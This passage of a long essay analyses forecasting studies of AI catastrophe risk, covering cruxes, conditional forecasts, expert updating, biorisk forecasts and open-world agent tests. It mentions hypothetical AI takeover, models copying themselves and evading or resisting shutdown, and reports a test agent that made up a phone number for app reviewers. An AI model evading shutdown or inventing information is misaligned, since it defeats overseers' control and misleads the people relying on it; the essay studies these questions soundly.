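The skeptics' green flags were much weaker. Skeptics gave a 5 percent chance that corporate investment in AI would fall to a quarter of its 2021 level or below, which would lower their median forecast from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. They gave a 3 percent chance to an enforced international pause of at least six months, which would lower it only to 0.09 percent. That second drop is so small that it may only reflect which forecasters happened to be at the median. Both events would slow AI down, which matters to people who expect very powerful systems eventually but not by 2100. James said that questions about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century would have drawn a substantially different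 answer.

The concerned group's clearest red flag was war between major powers, which would raise its median forecast from 25 to 40 percent. The pair of disasters appeared to be another red flag in the flash forecasts, but the in-depth forecasts suggested the opposite. The group's strongest green flags were the theoretical solution to alignment, which would lower the median to 2 percent, and the change of mind among the five researchers, which would lower it to 6 percent.

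Another green flag was the creation of a language model that would never describe violence, whatever a user typed, while staying good at a wide range of tasks. The concerned group gave this a 10 percent chance and would lower its risk forecast to 8 percent if it happened. The criteria required robust theoretical reasoning as well as resistance to deliberate attacks, so meeting them would mean that researchers understood the inner workings of these models far better than they did in 2023. The group cared about that understanding and little about the violence. Wesley considered the problem nearly as hard as alignment itself.

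For most of these events, the concerned group agreed on whether the event would make them more or less worried. All its members would become less worried if the alignment problem were solved, if the researchers changed their minds or if the government carried out enough of the proposed AI policies. All would become more worried if an AI wrote and released better AI software on its own, or if a robot could build the model Ferrari. Skeptics more often answered that an event would make no difference. A warning system based on these events would therefore work better for the concerned group, even though a few rare events would multiply the skeptics' forecasts by a larger factor.

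### Catastrophes outside the definition

All of these scores depend on what counts as a catastrophe. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement objected that the definition covered only about a quarter of the AI takeover catastrophes they expected. An AI might seize power and kill billions of people but leave more than a million alive, while the economy kept growing under its control. Or AI systems might gain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything. Humanity would have lost control of the future in both cases, but the answer to the study's ultimate question could still be no.

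The institute replied that it had first wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which counts a permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. After several interviews it could not find satisfactory criteria for a permanent dystopia, and its advisers on the concerned side thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough. A small amount of data on a different outcome, the death of more than 60 percent of humanity, also suggested that the cruxes would rank in much the same order.

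That is only a partial answer, because the alternative also counted deaths, and the reader's main worry was about control. Someone who learned that AI models could copy themselves and evade shutdown might become much more afraid of a takeover without thinking extinction much more likely, and the study would have recorded a weak crux. We don't know how often this happened, but the distinction mattered to at least one participant, who moved ten points of probability from extinction to other kinds of takeover.

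The same reader criticized the separate question about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, because it was unclear whether this would include people who chose to follow trustworthy AI advisers or gradually turned themselves into artificial minds. The institute agreed that its wording allowed for good outcomes and was ambiguous about a merger, and asked for better proposals. It also said that a question about AI with something like superintelligent abilities was among those it most regretted leaving out.

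## Whether people update as they said they would

Yael told the Forecasting Research Institute that a METR finding of dangerous abilities would lead to a forecast of 30.5 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated their scores as if all 22 participants would update as they said they would. Nobody can know before 2100 whether 30.5 percent would be the right forecast, but researchers could check whether Yael gives it as soon as METR reports such a finding. Evidence from the 2023 study and from older research on experts suggests that people often update differently than they had predicted, sometimes for good reasons.

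### The same questions asked twice

The institute asked participants for two forecasts on each of three of its cruxes, first a flash forecast and later an in-depth one. If people know how they would react to an event, the two answers should be similar. The figures below are medians.

| Question and time spent | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes |
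|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two escalating disasters, ten minutes | 9% | 37% | 0.2% | 0.32% |
| Two escalating disasters, one hour | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| ARC Evals finding, ten minutes | 40% | 20% | 1% | 0.25% |
| ARC Evals finding, one hour | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Four of 12 US policies, ten minutes | 65% | 20% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Five of 12 US policies, one hour | 36% | 18% | 50% | 0.1% |

In the flash forecasts, made after ten minutes' thought, the two disasters looked like one of the concerned group's strongest warning signs, raising its median from 25 to 37 percent. In the in-depth forecasts, made after an hour's thought, the group's median if the disasters happened was 17 percent, so it now treated them as a sign of lower risk. The skeptics' median if the disasters happened quadrupled between the flash and in-depth forecasts. As a result, the gap the two groups expected if the disasters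 happened shrank from more than a hundredfold to about thirteenfold.

The wording may explain part of the reversal. The in-depth version counted terrorist attacks with weapons that AI had made much more dangerous, and such attacks are weaker evidence that AI systems will escape human control. An hour also gives people time to think about how governments would respond to so many deaths. The median was also fragile because individual answers varied widely. If the answer to the question were yes, one concerned participant would have moved to 90 percent and another to 6 percent.

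The convergence score on the ARC Evals question barely changed, although the forecasts behind it did. The concerned group's median forecast if the testers found nothing was 12 percent in the flash version and 22.8 percent in the in-depth version. On the policy question, the two camps nearly swapped positions. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of a yes rose from 15 to 50 percent, even though the institute had made the condition harder to meet.

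Some participants noticed the problem themselves. Yael wrote "I'm really confused" about the ARC Evals question and admitted that the answer partly conflicted with one given to another question. One skeptic also answered a series of questions from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that break the path to catastrophe into steps. These answers implied a probability about a hundredth of the skeptic's direct forecast. The skeptic then lowered the direct forecast from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, which removed very little of the discrepancy.

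Checking for contradictions does not catch reversals like the one on disasters, because almost any conditional forecast is consistent when the event is unlikely. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25 percent and the chance of the disasters at 5 percent. If their forecast of the risk after the disasters goes from 0 to 100 percent, the implied risk without the disasters only falls from 26.3 to 21.1 percent, and both figures look plausible.

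### Policy news and policy questions

Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that concerned participants often expected to learn little from questions about particular policies, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. Little regulation had been enacted at that point.

The in-depth policy question suggests how much news would justify such a change. The concerned group's median forecasts were 18 percent if the US government carried out five of the policies and 27.8 percent if it did not. Someone with these two forecasts could go from 25 to 20 percent only if the chance of the policies rose from about 28 to about 80 percent. Two months of public statements hardly seem enough to justify that increase.

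These participants may have been reacting to something broader than American law, such as a better chance of international coordination. The institute had asked one broader question, whether at least 15 percent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2030 Gallup poll. The concerned group's median forecast was 25 percent if they did and 20.5 percent if they did not, so more public worry was, if anything, a sign of higher risk. In the spring of 2023, however, one participant halved a forecast partly because public worry was growing.

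The two reactions can be consistent. A change of mood in 2023 could mean people were paying attention in time, whereas 15 percent of Americans might name AI in 2030 only because something had gone badly wrong.

### An event and the world around it

The institute's prompt did not specify whether participants should judge an event's own effects, "all else equal", or treat the event as evidence about the world. Based on participants' written reasons, Rosenberg and colleagues think most did the latter.

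The two readings can give opposite answers. In a hypothetical example, a law that requires companies to test their AI systems always cuts the risk of catastrophe by a quarter, and there is a 30 percent chance of a serious AI accident before 2030. If there is an accident, the law lowers the risk from 40 percent to 30 percent. If there isn't, the law lowers it from 10 percent to 7.5 percent. Politicians pass the law 80 percent of the time after an accident and 20 percent of the time otherwise.

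The overall chance of the law is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38 percent, and the overall risk is about 16 percent. If the law passes, there has probably been an accident, and the risk is

(0.24 × 0.30 + 0.14 × 0.075) / 0.38 = 21.7 percent.

So a forecaster should become more worried on hearing that the law has passed, even though the law makes everyone safer. Someone who answers "all else equal" in 2023 and reacts to the whole situation in 2030 will seem not to have updated as they said they would, when in fact they were answering two different questions.

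Even a forecaster who sticks to one reading should not expect to end up at exactly 21.7 percent, because that figure is an average of two forecasts. By the time the law passes, everyone will know whether there has been an accident, and the right forecast will be either 30 or 7.5 percent. Similarly, Yael could honestly end up at 15 or 45 percent after a finding by METR if the circumstances justified it. This makes a broken promise hard to recognize, because someone who just dislikes the result can also appeal to the circumstances.

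### Different events behind the same yes

Alex Lawsen objects that each camp pictures a different event when it imagines a crux resolving yes. For example, suppose the question "Will an AI resist being shut down?" could resolve yes in only two ways. In the mild case, a model gets around an off switch in a laboratory test and technically meets the criteria. In the severe case, a model defeats a government's serious attempt to turn it off.

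Now suppose a skeptic and a concerned person agree completely about what each case would mean. Both would put the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent after the mild case and 40 percent after the grave one. They disagree only about which is more likely. If the answer is yes, the skeptic thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it will be the grave case, and the concerned person thinks there is a 75 percent chance. Their conditional forecasts are then

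skeptic: 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.9 percent

concerned: 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 2 = 30.5 percent.

The pair would agree once either case happened. The concerned person would go to 2 percent after the mild case, and the skeptic would go to 40 percent after the grave one. An analyst who saw only their promised figures, 30.5 percent for the concerned person and 4 percent for the skeptic, would conclude that they disagreed sharply about what a yes means.

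Real participants would also disagree about the danger after each case, so this effect can explain only part of the gap between the camps. A researcher could estimate how much of the gap it explains by describing the mild and grave cases separately and asking for a forecast on each. This would require more questions, and participants would still have to imagine some details of each case.

### Experts who lost their bets

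Long before the AI study, Tetlock tested whether experts changed their minds as promised. For *Expert Political Judgment*, published in 2005, he followed political experts for almost 20 years and asked them about future events such as elections and economic growth. He also had experts make what he called reputational bets, in which they said how likely an outcome was if their own view was right and how likely it was if a rival view was right. After the event, Bayes' rule gave how much confidence in their view they should gain or lose. Tetlock's earlier chapter, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, describes studies that tracked experts' reactions as their conditional forecasts appeared to succeed or fail.

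Tetlock placed the experts on a scale from hedgehogs to foxes, two types borrowed from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything, while foxes combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, reports how much each type updated their beliefs as a share of what Bayes' rule required.

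| | After a wrong forecast | After a right forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | 19% | 80% |
| Foxes | 59% | 60% |

Some hedgehogs even became more confident after being wrong.

For example, suppose an expert is 80 percent sure of a theory. If the theory is right, a government has a 20 percent chance of falling within five years, and if the rival theory is right, it has a 60 percent chance. If the government falls, the expert's confidence should drop to 57 percent by Bayes' rule, a loss of 23 points. A typical hedgehog would lower it by about 4 points and a typical fox by about 13. If the government survives, confidence should rise by 9 points. The hedgehog would raise it by about 7 and the fox by about 5.

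The expert's own numbers imply a 28 percent chance that the government will fall. Someone who follows Bayes' rule therefore expects no change in confidence on average, because the large possible loss balances the smaller but likelier gain. The fox moves too little in both directions, and the average change is still close to zero. The hedgehog, however, can expect to gain about 4 points. Hedgehogs who kept making such bets would grow more confident over the years even if their theories were no better than their rivals'.

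The experts seldom simply refused to update. They gave reasons, and Tetlock sorted these into seven kinds:

- the logic of the test was flawed
- an unlikely outside shock had interfered
- the prediction had almost come true
- it would still come true later
- politics was too unpredictable for the failure to mean much
- the mistake was the right one to make, given the stakes
- it was just bad luck

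Any of these explanations can be true in a given case, so the stronger evidence of bias is that experts applied them unevenly. In another review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins notes that forecasters often asked for credit for near misses, but almost none gave it to others who had predicted something that didn't happen.

Both camps from 2023 could make excuses of this kind. If nobody has found the three dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, a concerned participant can say that they will come later. If METR does find them, a skeptic can say that the test was flawed, an objection Blake and Eve partly raised in advance. Such an objection deserves more respect when it is made beforehand, because the person does not yet know which side it will help.

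Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs also complained that the questions covered too short a period, and said that the long-run trends were clear even if particular events were not. Collins answers that hedgehogs held many conflicting views, so only a few could be right about any such trend. The complaint is more reasonable for AI risk, since the disputed question is about 2100. Conditional forecasts help because they commit each person in advance to a view of how much events before 2030 should count.

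Rosenberg and colleagues did not place participants on Tetlock's hedgehog-fox scale, so we can't conclude that the concerned group were hedgehogs because they trusted long theoretical arguments, or that the skeptics were foxes because most were superforecasters. A person can also hold an alarming view and still be quite willing to give it up.

Imagining outcomes in detail made them seem more likely to experts, especially foxes. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then had them give probabilities for a number of detailed scenarios. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but on average they added up to 1.58, and among foxes to 2.09. People making a conditional forecast also imagine an event and what might follow from it, which could inflate their estimates in the same way. The people most likely to update as they said they would may therefore be worse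 at judging in advance how much they should update.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) propose making such bets a standard part of adversarial collaborations. Rival schools would negotiate the terms, and scorecards would give them a reason to honor the results. Tetlock and colleagues name the scorecards after Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who judged research programs partly by whether their revisions predicted anything new or only explained away failures.

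### A test of two theories of consciousness

The best-known recent example comes from neuroscience. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* the results of an adversarial collaboration between supporters of two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and areas at the front of the brain play an important role. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how tightly a system's parts affect one another, and places it mainly toward the back of the brain. Both sides registered their predictions in advance, and the consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at pictures.

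Each theory passed some tests and failed others. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as a picture was in view, but the researchers did not find this. Supporters of the workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the picture disappeared, but this was mostly missing.

The theorists then disagreed about how much the failures mattered. Possible explanations included too few electrodes in the right places and viewers who might not have paid attention when a picture vanished. Both would count as flawed tests in Tetlock's categories. After the first results came out in 2023, more than 100 researchers outside the project signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiments had tested predictions that some theorists had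 made but that did not follow from the theory's core ideas.

The collaboration was still valuable, because nobody can now deny that the predictions failed. But the two sides had agreed only on what each theory predicted, not on a number for how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in it. The 2023 participants did give such numbers. If they find a reason to give an unwelcome result less weight, others will at least be able to see how much less they updated than they said they would.

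### How accurate conditional forecasts are

Rosenberg and colleagues know of little evidence on whether people make accurate conditional forecasts. One difficulty is that forecasters get little feedback, because nobody can score a forecast if its condition never comes true. When that happens, a prediction market has to refund the bets on the question.

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested the AI systems of the time on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse, apparently because they did not entirely understand the concept. Specialists told Alexander in November 2026 that they expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasting, but would not guess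 whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. The institute expects a new experiment to give a better measure within a few months.

People may not share this weakness, but the result shows that a forecaster can be excellent at ordinary questions and much worse at conditional ones. This matters for the 2023 study because the superforecasters among the skeptics had earned their reputation on ordinary questions.

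AI forecasters may also help separate an event's effects from what it reveals about the world. In Alexander's example, a forecaster says the economy is likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. This could be because Democratic policies would do harm, or because a bad economy before the election would help the Democrats win. One remedy is to forecast each combination of background conditions separately, such as a good or bad economy before the election, and change only the winner. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but not for an AI. At least one company is trying something similar, though no studies have shown how well it works.

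Nobody can replay an election with a different winner, so the institute uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved position, change one thing and play on as often as they like. They can then compare ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts with what happens in the game. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting history, but the difference in accuracy between the three kinds of forecast may be similar in both.

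None of this measures whether people update as they said they would. To find out, researchers would have to go back and ask them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public package of the study's code and data, contains each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias. These records should protect against hindsight bias, which led many of Tetlock's experts to remember giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had.

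However, a single survey in 2030 would be hard to interpret. Riley promised to become less worried if no testers found the three dangerous abilities, and more worried if the alignment researchers did not halve their estimates. If both conditions are met, Riley can keep at most one of these promises. The institute would learn more by asking participants, soon after each important event, what they now forecast and how much of any change they attribute to that event.

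## Later exercises with stated cruxes, 2024 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since followed up with forecasters after an important result at least once, but the subject was biological risk and the group was new. It has also looked for cruxes by interviewing experts individually instead of bringing two camps together. Outside the institute, writers who disagree about the future of AI have published a joint statement, and researchers with differing expectations have begun to test what AI agents can do.

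### Interviews that became trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. The interviewer then asked for an event, usually by 2030, that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would greatly change this estimate. Assuming that event had happened, the interviewee looked for another by about 2050, and then a third by 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each event and gives the chance of extinction at the end of each path. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

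Staff turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, choosing thresholds that left both answers possible. One question is whether AI systems in some country will do any of five things by 2030, such as freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of the population for over a year or keeping at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

Eight superforecasters from the 2023 study spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each shortlisted one. Eleven experts from the institute's list of candidates for the concerned group answered three or six questions each. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25 percent, and the experts put it at 16.8 percent. The scores below are shares of the maximum value of information, as in 2023, but they are means instead of medians. The multipliers are the average factors by which a yes answer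 would change a person's forecast.

| Event | Superforecasters: score | Superforecasters: multiplier | Experts: score | Experts: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI restricts many people's money, votes or movement by 2030 | 3.55% | 13.4 | 1.26% | 1.9 |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the world responds poorly | 6.34% | 23.2 | not asked | not asked |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI for seeking power by 2050 | 1.59% | 2.4 | 3.00% | 1.4 |
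| Heavy spending on AI but poor safety by 2070 | 0.54% | 1.3 | 10.19% | 4.2 |
| No AI that is both highly capable and aligned by 2070 | 0.37% | 0.8 | 14.71% | 1.5 |

Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the first ranked highest in both groups. Its rank among the superforecasters was almost entirely due to one person, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance and would raise their risk estimate from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. That answer scored 25 percent of the maximum. The other seven averaged about half a percent, with an average multiplier of 1, meaning no change. McCaslin and colleagues prefer the mean because an unusual opinion in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is a good reason to examine the question more closely, but the ranking is weak evidence of what skeptical superforecasters in general would find alarming.

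In the last row, experts would become more worried if no capable, aligned AI existed by 2070, while superforecasters would become slightly less worried. The superforecasters may have taken this to mean that nobody had managed to build a very capable AI at all.

The one-minute round filtered the questions poorly. It eliminated the question about a million deaths, which scored highest among the superforecasters when the team restored it in a later survey. To save the experts' time, the team had also asked five colleagues to guess which questions the experts would value. For the 2030 questions, these guesses ran opposite to the experts' own ratings. A question about AI making purchases on its own, drawn at random from the low-scoring questions, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions.

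To see whether the interviews were worth the effort, the team compared 13 of the tree questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the popular questions. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. Among questions with later deadlines, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not significant.

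Without the single answer that scored 25 percent, the ninefold advantage would fall to roughly sixfold. The comparison also favors the trees because most of their questions had already passed a round of scoring by the same eight people, whereas the team chose the popular questions by their number of users. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the whole process of interviewing, writing and filtering than for interviews alone. Users of forecasting sites are usually not looking for cruxes anyway. The difference in subject matter is easier to interpret. Harm done by AI was the subject of 20 percent of the tree questions, compared with 7 percent of those on the sites.

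In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters also forecast combinations of events, which nobody had done in the 2023 study. The institute chose four events that would be bad news and asked about all 16 possible combinations of outcomes. The group's combined forecast of extinction would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four happened and fall to about 0.3 times that level if none did.

This survey also picked up a change of view. Since July 2023, one of the seven had gone from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and another from 1 to 4.2 percent, while the other five had not moved. The second person's new forecast was higher than any skeptic's final forecast in the 2023 study, even though extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe. McCaslin and colleagues say that either the events of the intervening months or the exercise itself could have caused the changes. Neither person had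 tied the increase to a crux beforehand. (The published group average of 0.94 percent makes the shift look larger than it was, because the institute calculated it from separately averaged parts. The seven individual forecasts cannot average more than about 0.8 percent.)

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* series, which opened in August 2024, lets anyone forecast four of the most informative questions and estimate how each answer would affect the chance of extinction. When questions begin to resolve in 2030, McCaslin and colleagues hope to find out whether forecasters update as they expected to.

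### A threshold that arrived early

One of the institute's cruxes came true within months. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes its 2025 study of biological risk, which asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments in early 2026. The generalists gave similar answers.

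Someone with both forecasts could not coherently give the threshold more than a 20 percent chance. Most participants did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030. But by April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists.

The condition was met, and the organization that had written it confirmed this. But neither the memo nor the institute's newsletter post, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, mentions asking the participants for new forecasts, so we don't know whether the median expert's forecast moved to 1.5 percent. An expert who had expected AI to reach the threshold in the 2030s might have decided that the danger was closer, or that the test was easier than it had looked.

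The experts also thought that governments and companies could undo most of the increase. In a more extreme scenario, where AI had given half of all non-experts a dangerous laboratory ability, their median forecast was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen customers and orders. An expert who expected such measures could reasonably have kept their forecast below 1.5 percent.

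The institute did ask people twice in a later project, with a different sample. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes forecasts of a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use mid-2025 AI models. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would succeed and forecast the risk of a large human-caused outbreak.

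| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between novices with AI and those without it was not statistically significant. The paper on the trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, does report a modest benefit, since novices with AI were more likely to get through the intermediate steps. But most forecasters had expected a much larger benefit.

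Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best responded in much the same way, with six lowering their forecast, eight leaving it unchanged and one raising it.

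The direction makes sense, and the many unchanged forecasts may also be reasonable. The trial tested models from mid-2025, whereas the question was about 2028, and the forecasters expected AI to help novices more in future trials. They said that if a repeat with newer models found that 25 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 5 percent of the others, their median forecast would be 0.7 percent. If half the AI group succeeded, it would be 1.3 percent.

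This is the closest anyone has come to checking whether forecasters revise their forecasts as they said they would, but Parry and colleagues give medians and counts and do not compare each person's new forecast with what that person had said a given result would mean. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers by the second survey. Their forecasts ended up noticeably closer together, and nobody can tell how much of this came from the trial and how much from seeing those answers.

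Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, four months after o3 met the earlier study's threshold. If experts had updated as the first group said they would, the new group's initial forecast should have been around 1.5 percent. It was 0.3 percent. The groups contained different people, the second survey defined an outbreak a little more broadly, and some forecasters may not have heard about o3. Still, a fivefold increase should have been visible, so the conditional forecast of 1.5 percent was probably a poor guide to what specialists would think once the threshold was met.

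### What opposed authors could agree on

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves extremely fast.

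Members of the two teams debated at least three times. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, called the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". It expected AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years, which would make the other side's calculations about the limits of AI irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that a middle ground was hard to find and that people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding another.

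In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for something about the near future on which the teams strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find nothing. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the teams had in common, and the others revised it until it represented their views. The result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), appeared that November.

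Both teams thought that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They also agreed that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do almost everything people can do, but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029, and that until then AI would not discover new science on its own. On policy, they agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, that AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures, and that governments should watch for any company trying to automate AI research in secret.

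The workshop had the same problem as the 2022 tournament. When both teams make the same forecast, the outcome can't show which team is right. For example, if AI makes a scientific discovery on its own before 2029, both teams will have been wrong.

The more useful statements are conditional. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. These statements are cruxes because they link an event to what it would mean for their view, but neither comes with a number, a judge or detailed criteria. The first also leaves them room not to concede, because they define strong AGI partly by its surroundings and think their framework could survive if strong AGI came about slowly through real-world use.

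In the joint text, the *AI 2027* team makes no matching concession, such as naming a level of progress by 2030 that would make its members give up the idea of rapid self-improvement. One commenter asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The team's members had already revised their timelines somewhat, without having committed in advance to any test. When they published their scenario, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By November 2025 they had moved these dates to 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively, because of events since publication and improvements to their forecasting model.

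The two teams said they were still working together on measurements that would show early which future was coming. These could supply what the text lacks if each team says in advance what it would conclude from them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter also published the 2024 essay that Cotra sympathized with. One reason for that sympathy is that Cotra thinks governments with looser standards of evidence would be more likely to ban vaccines and adopt other harmful policies than to write thoughtful AI safety rules. Cotra also lists a record of whose predictions came true among the things that build scientific consensus, which gives both sides a reason to write down their predictions.

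### Testing agents in the open world

Kapoor and Narayanan also belong to CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRUX as a team of researchers from universities, government, industry and nonprofits with varied expectations about AI. None of the three *AI 2027* authors who took part in the joint text co-wrote the paper, so it does not directly continue that work.

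The team gives an AI agent one long, messy task in the real world and studies in detail what it does. Benchmarks can overstate AI's abilities, because developers can train for any task precise enough to be graded automatically. They can also understate those abilities when an agent fails because of an incidental obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA.

For the first test, the team asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The team decided beforehand to count publication as success and to record how often a person had to step in. The main result therefore depended on Apple's review. The agent wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and the app appeared in the store ten days later.

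The agent made two notable mistakes. It couldn't find login details that the team had already given it, so a person had to help. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for one. The test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went into building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had approved it. Four weeks before publishing, the team warned Apple that spammers might soon submit thousands of apps.

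Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers can't easily repeat a single trial like this one, that human help blurs the result, and that a second run might go differently. The test is also limited as a way to settle disagreements, because people can agree on whether it met its clear criterion for success and still draw different conclusions about the next decade. Those who expect rapid change can cite the 45 minutes, while those who expect gradual change can cite the missing login details and the ten days of waiting for an institution to act.

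The team next studied a question closer to the main dispute. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), it gave agents the central research question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the work. They know the problems unusually well, but they may favor their own approaches. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but engineering was only one part of what the judges assessed.

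Forecasts of explosive progress depend on AI being able to do this kind of research. Kapoor and Narayanan have said that they themselves are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself, so both teams have reason to care about the grades. The tests would become full cruxes if both teams said in advance what grade, over how many papers, would change their forecasts and by how much.

### Why a bet is not yet a crux

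Public bets seem to be a simpler way to hold people to their predictions. In the best-known bet about AI, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass a strict version of the Turing test by the end of 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet that none would. To pass, the computer must convince human judges in conversation that it is a person.

McCaslin and colleagues included the bet in their survey because it was the most popular AI question on Metaculus with a date around 2030. On average, the superforecasters gave Kurzweil a 43 percent chance of winning, and the experts gave him 57 percent. But they would learn almost nothing about extinction risk from the result. The question scored 0.27 percent of the maximum with the superforecasters and 0.15 percent with the experts. A superforecaster with the group's average figures would raise their estimate of extinction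 risk from 0.25 to about 0.28 percent if Kurzweil won, and lower it to 0.23 percent if he lost. The average expert, by contrast, would become slightly less worried if he won.

An event is a crux for someone if their larger view depends on it, but a bet on the event requires two people who disagree about how likely it is. For example, Blake and Yael, the pair from the 2023 study, had reason to bet on the ARC Evals question because Blake gave a yes a 15 percent chance and Yael gave it 31.5 percent. If Yael paid Blake $23 for a promise of $100 if the answer was yes, Yael would expect to gain $8.50 on average and Blake would expect to gain $8.

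If the answer then turned out to be yes, Blake would lose $77 on the bet but raise the forecast of catastrophe only from 0.20 to 0.22 percent. Blake would have kept every promise while conceding almost nothing about the danger, so the payment would not be a victory for the concerned side. The result would be some evidence of who predicts AI testing better, and so a reason to trust Yael a little more on such matters, though how much more is open to dispute.

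An important crux can also give the two camps nothing to bet on. In 2023, the median members of both camps thought a theoretical solution to alignment equally likely, even though it was the concerned group's strongest green flag.

Betting gives people a financial reason to be careful, which the 2023 forecasts lacked. The institute paid participants by the hour, so a careless probability cost them nothing. The two methods are easy to combine. Before the event, each bettor would also write down the forecast of catastrophe they would give after winning and the one they would give after losing.

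## The first indicators to resolve: the 2022 questions scored in 2025

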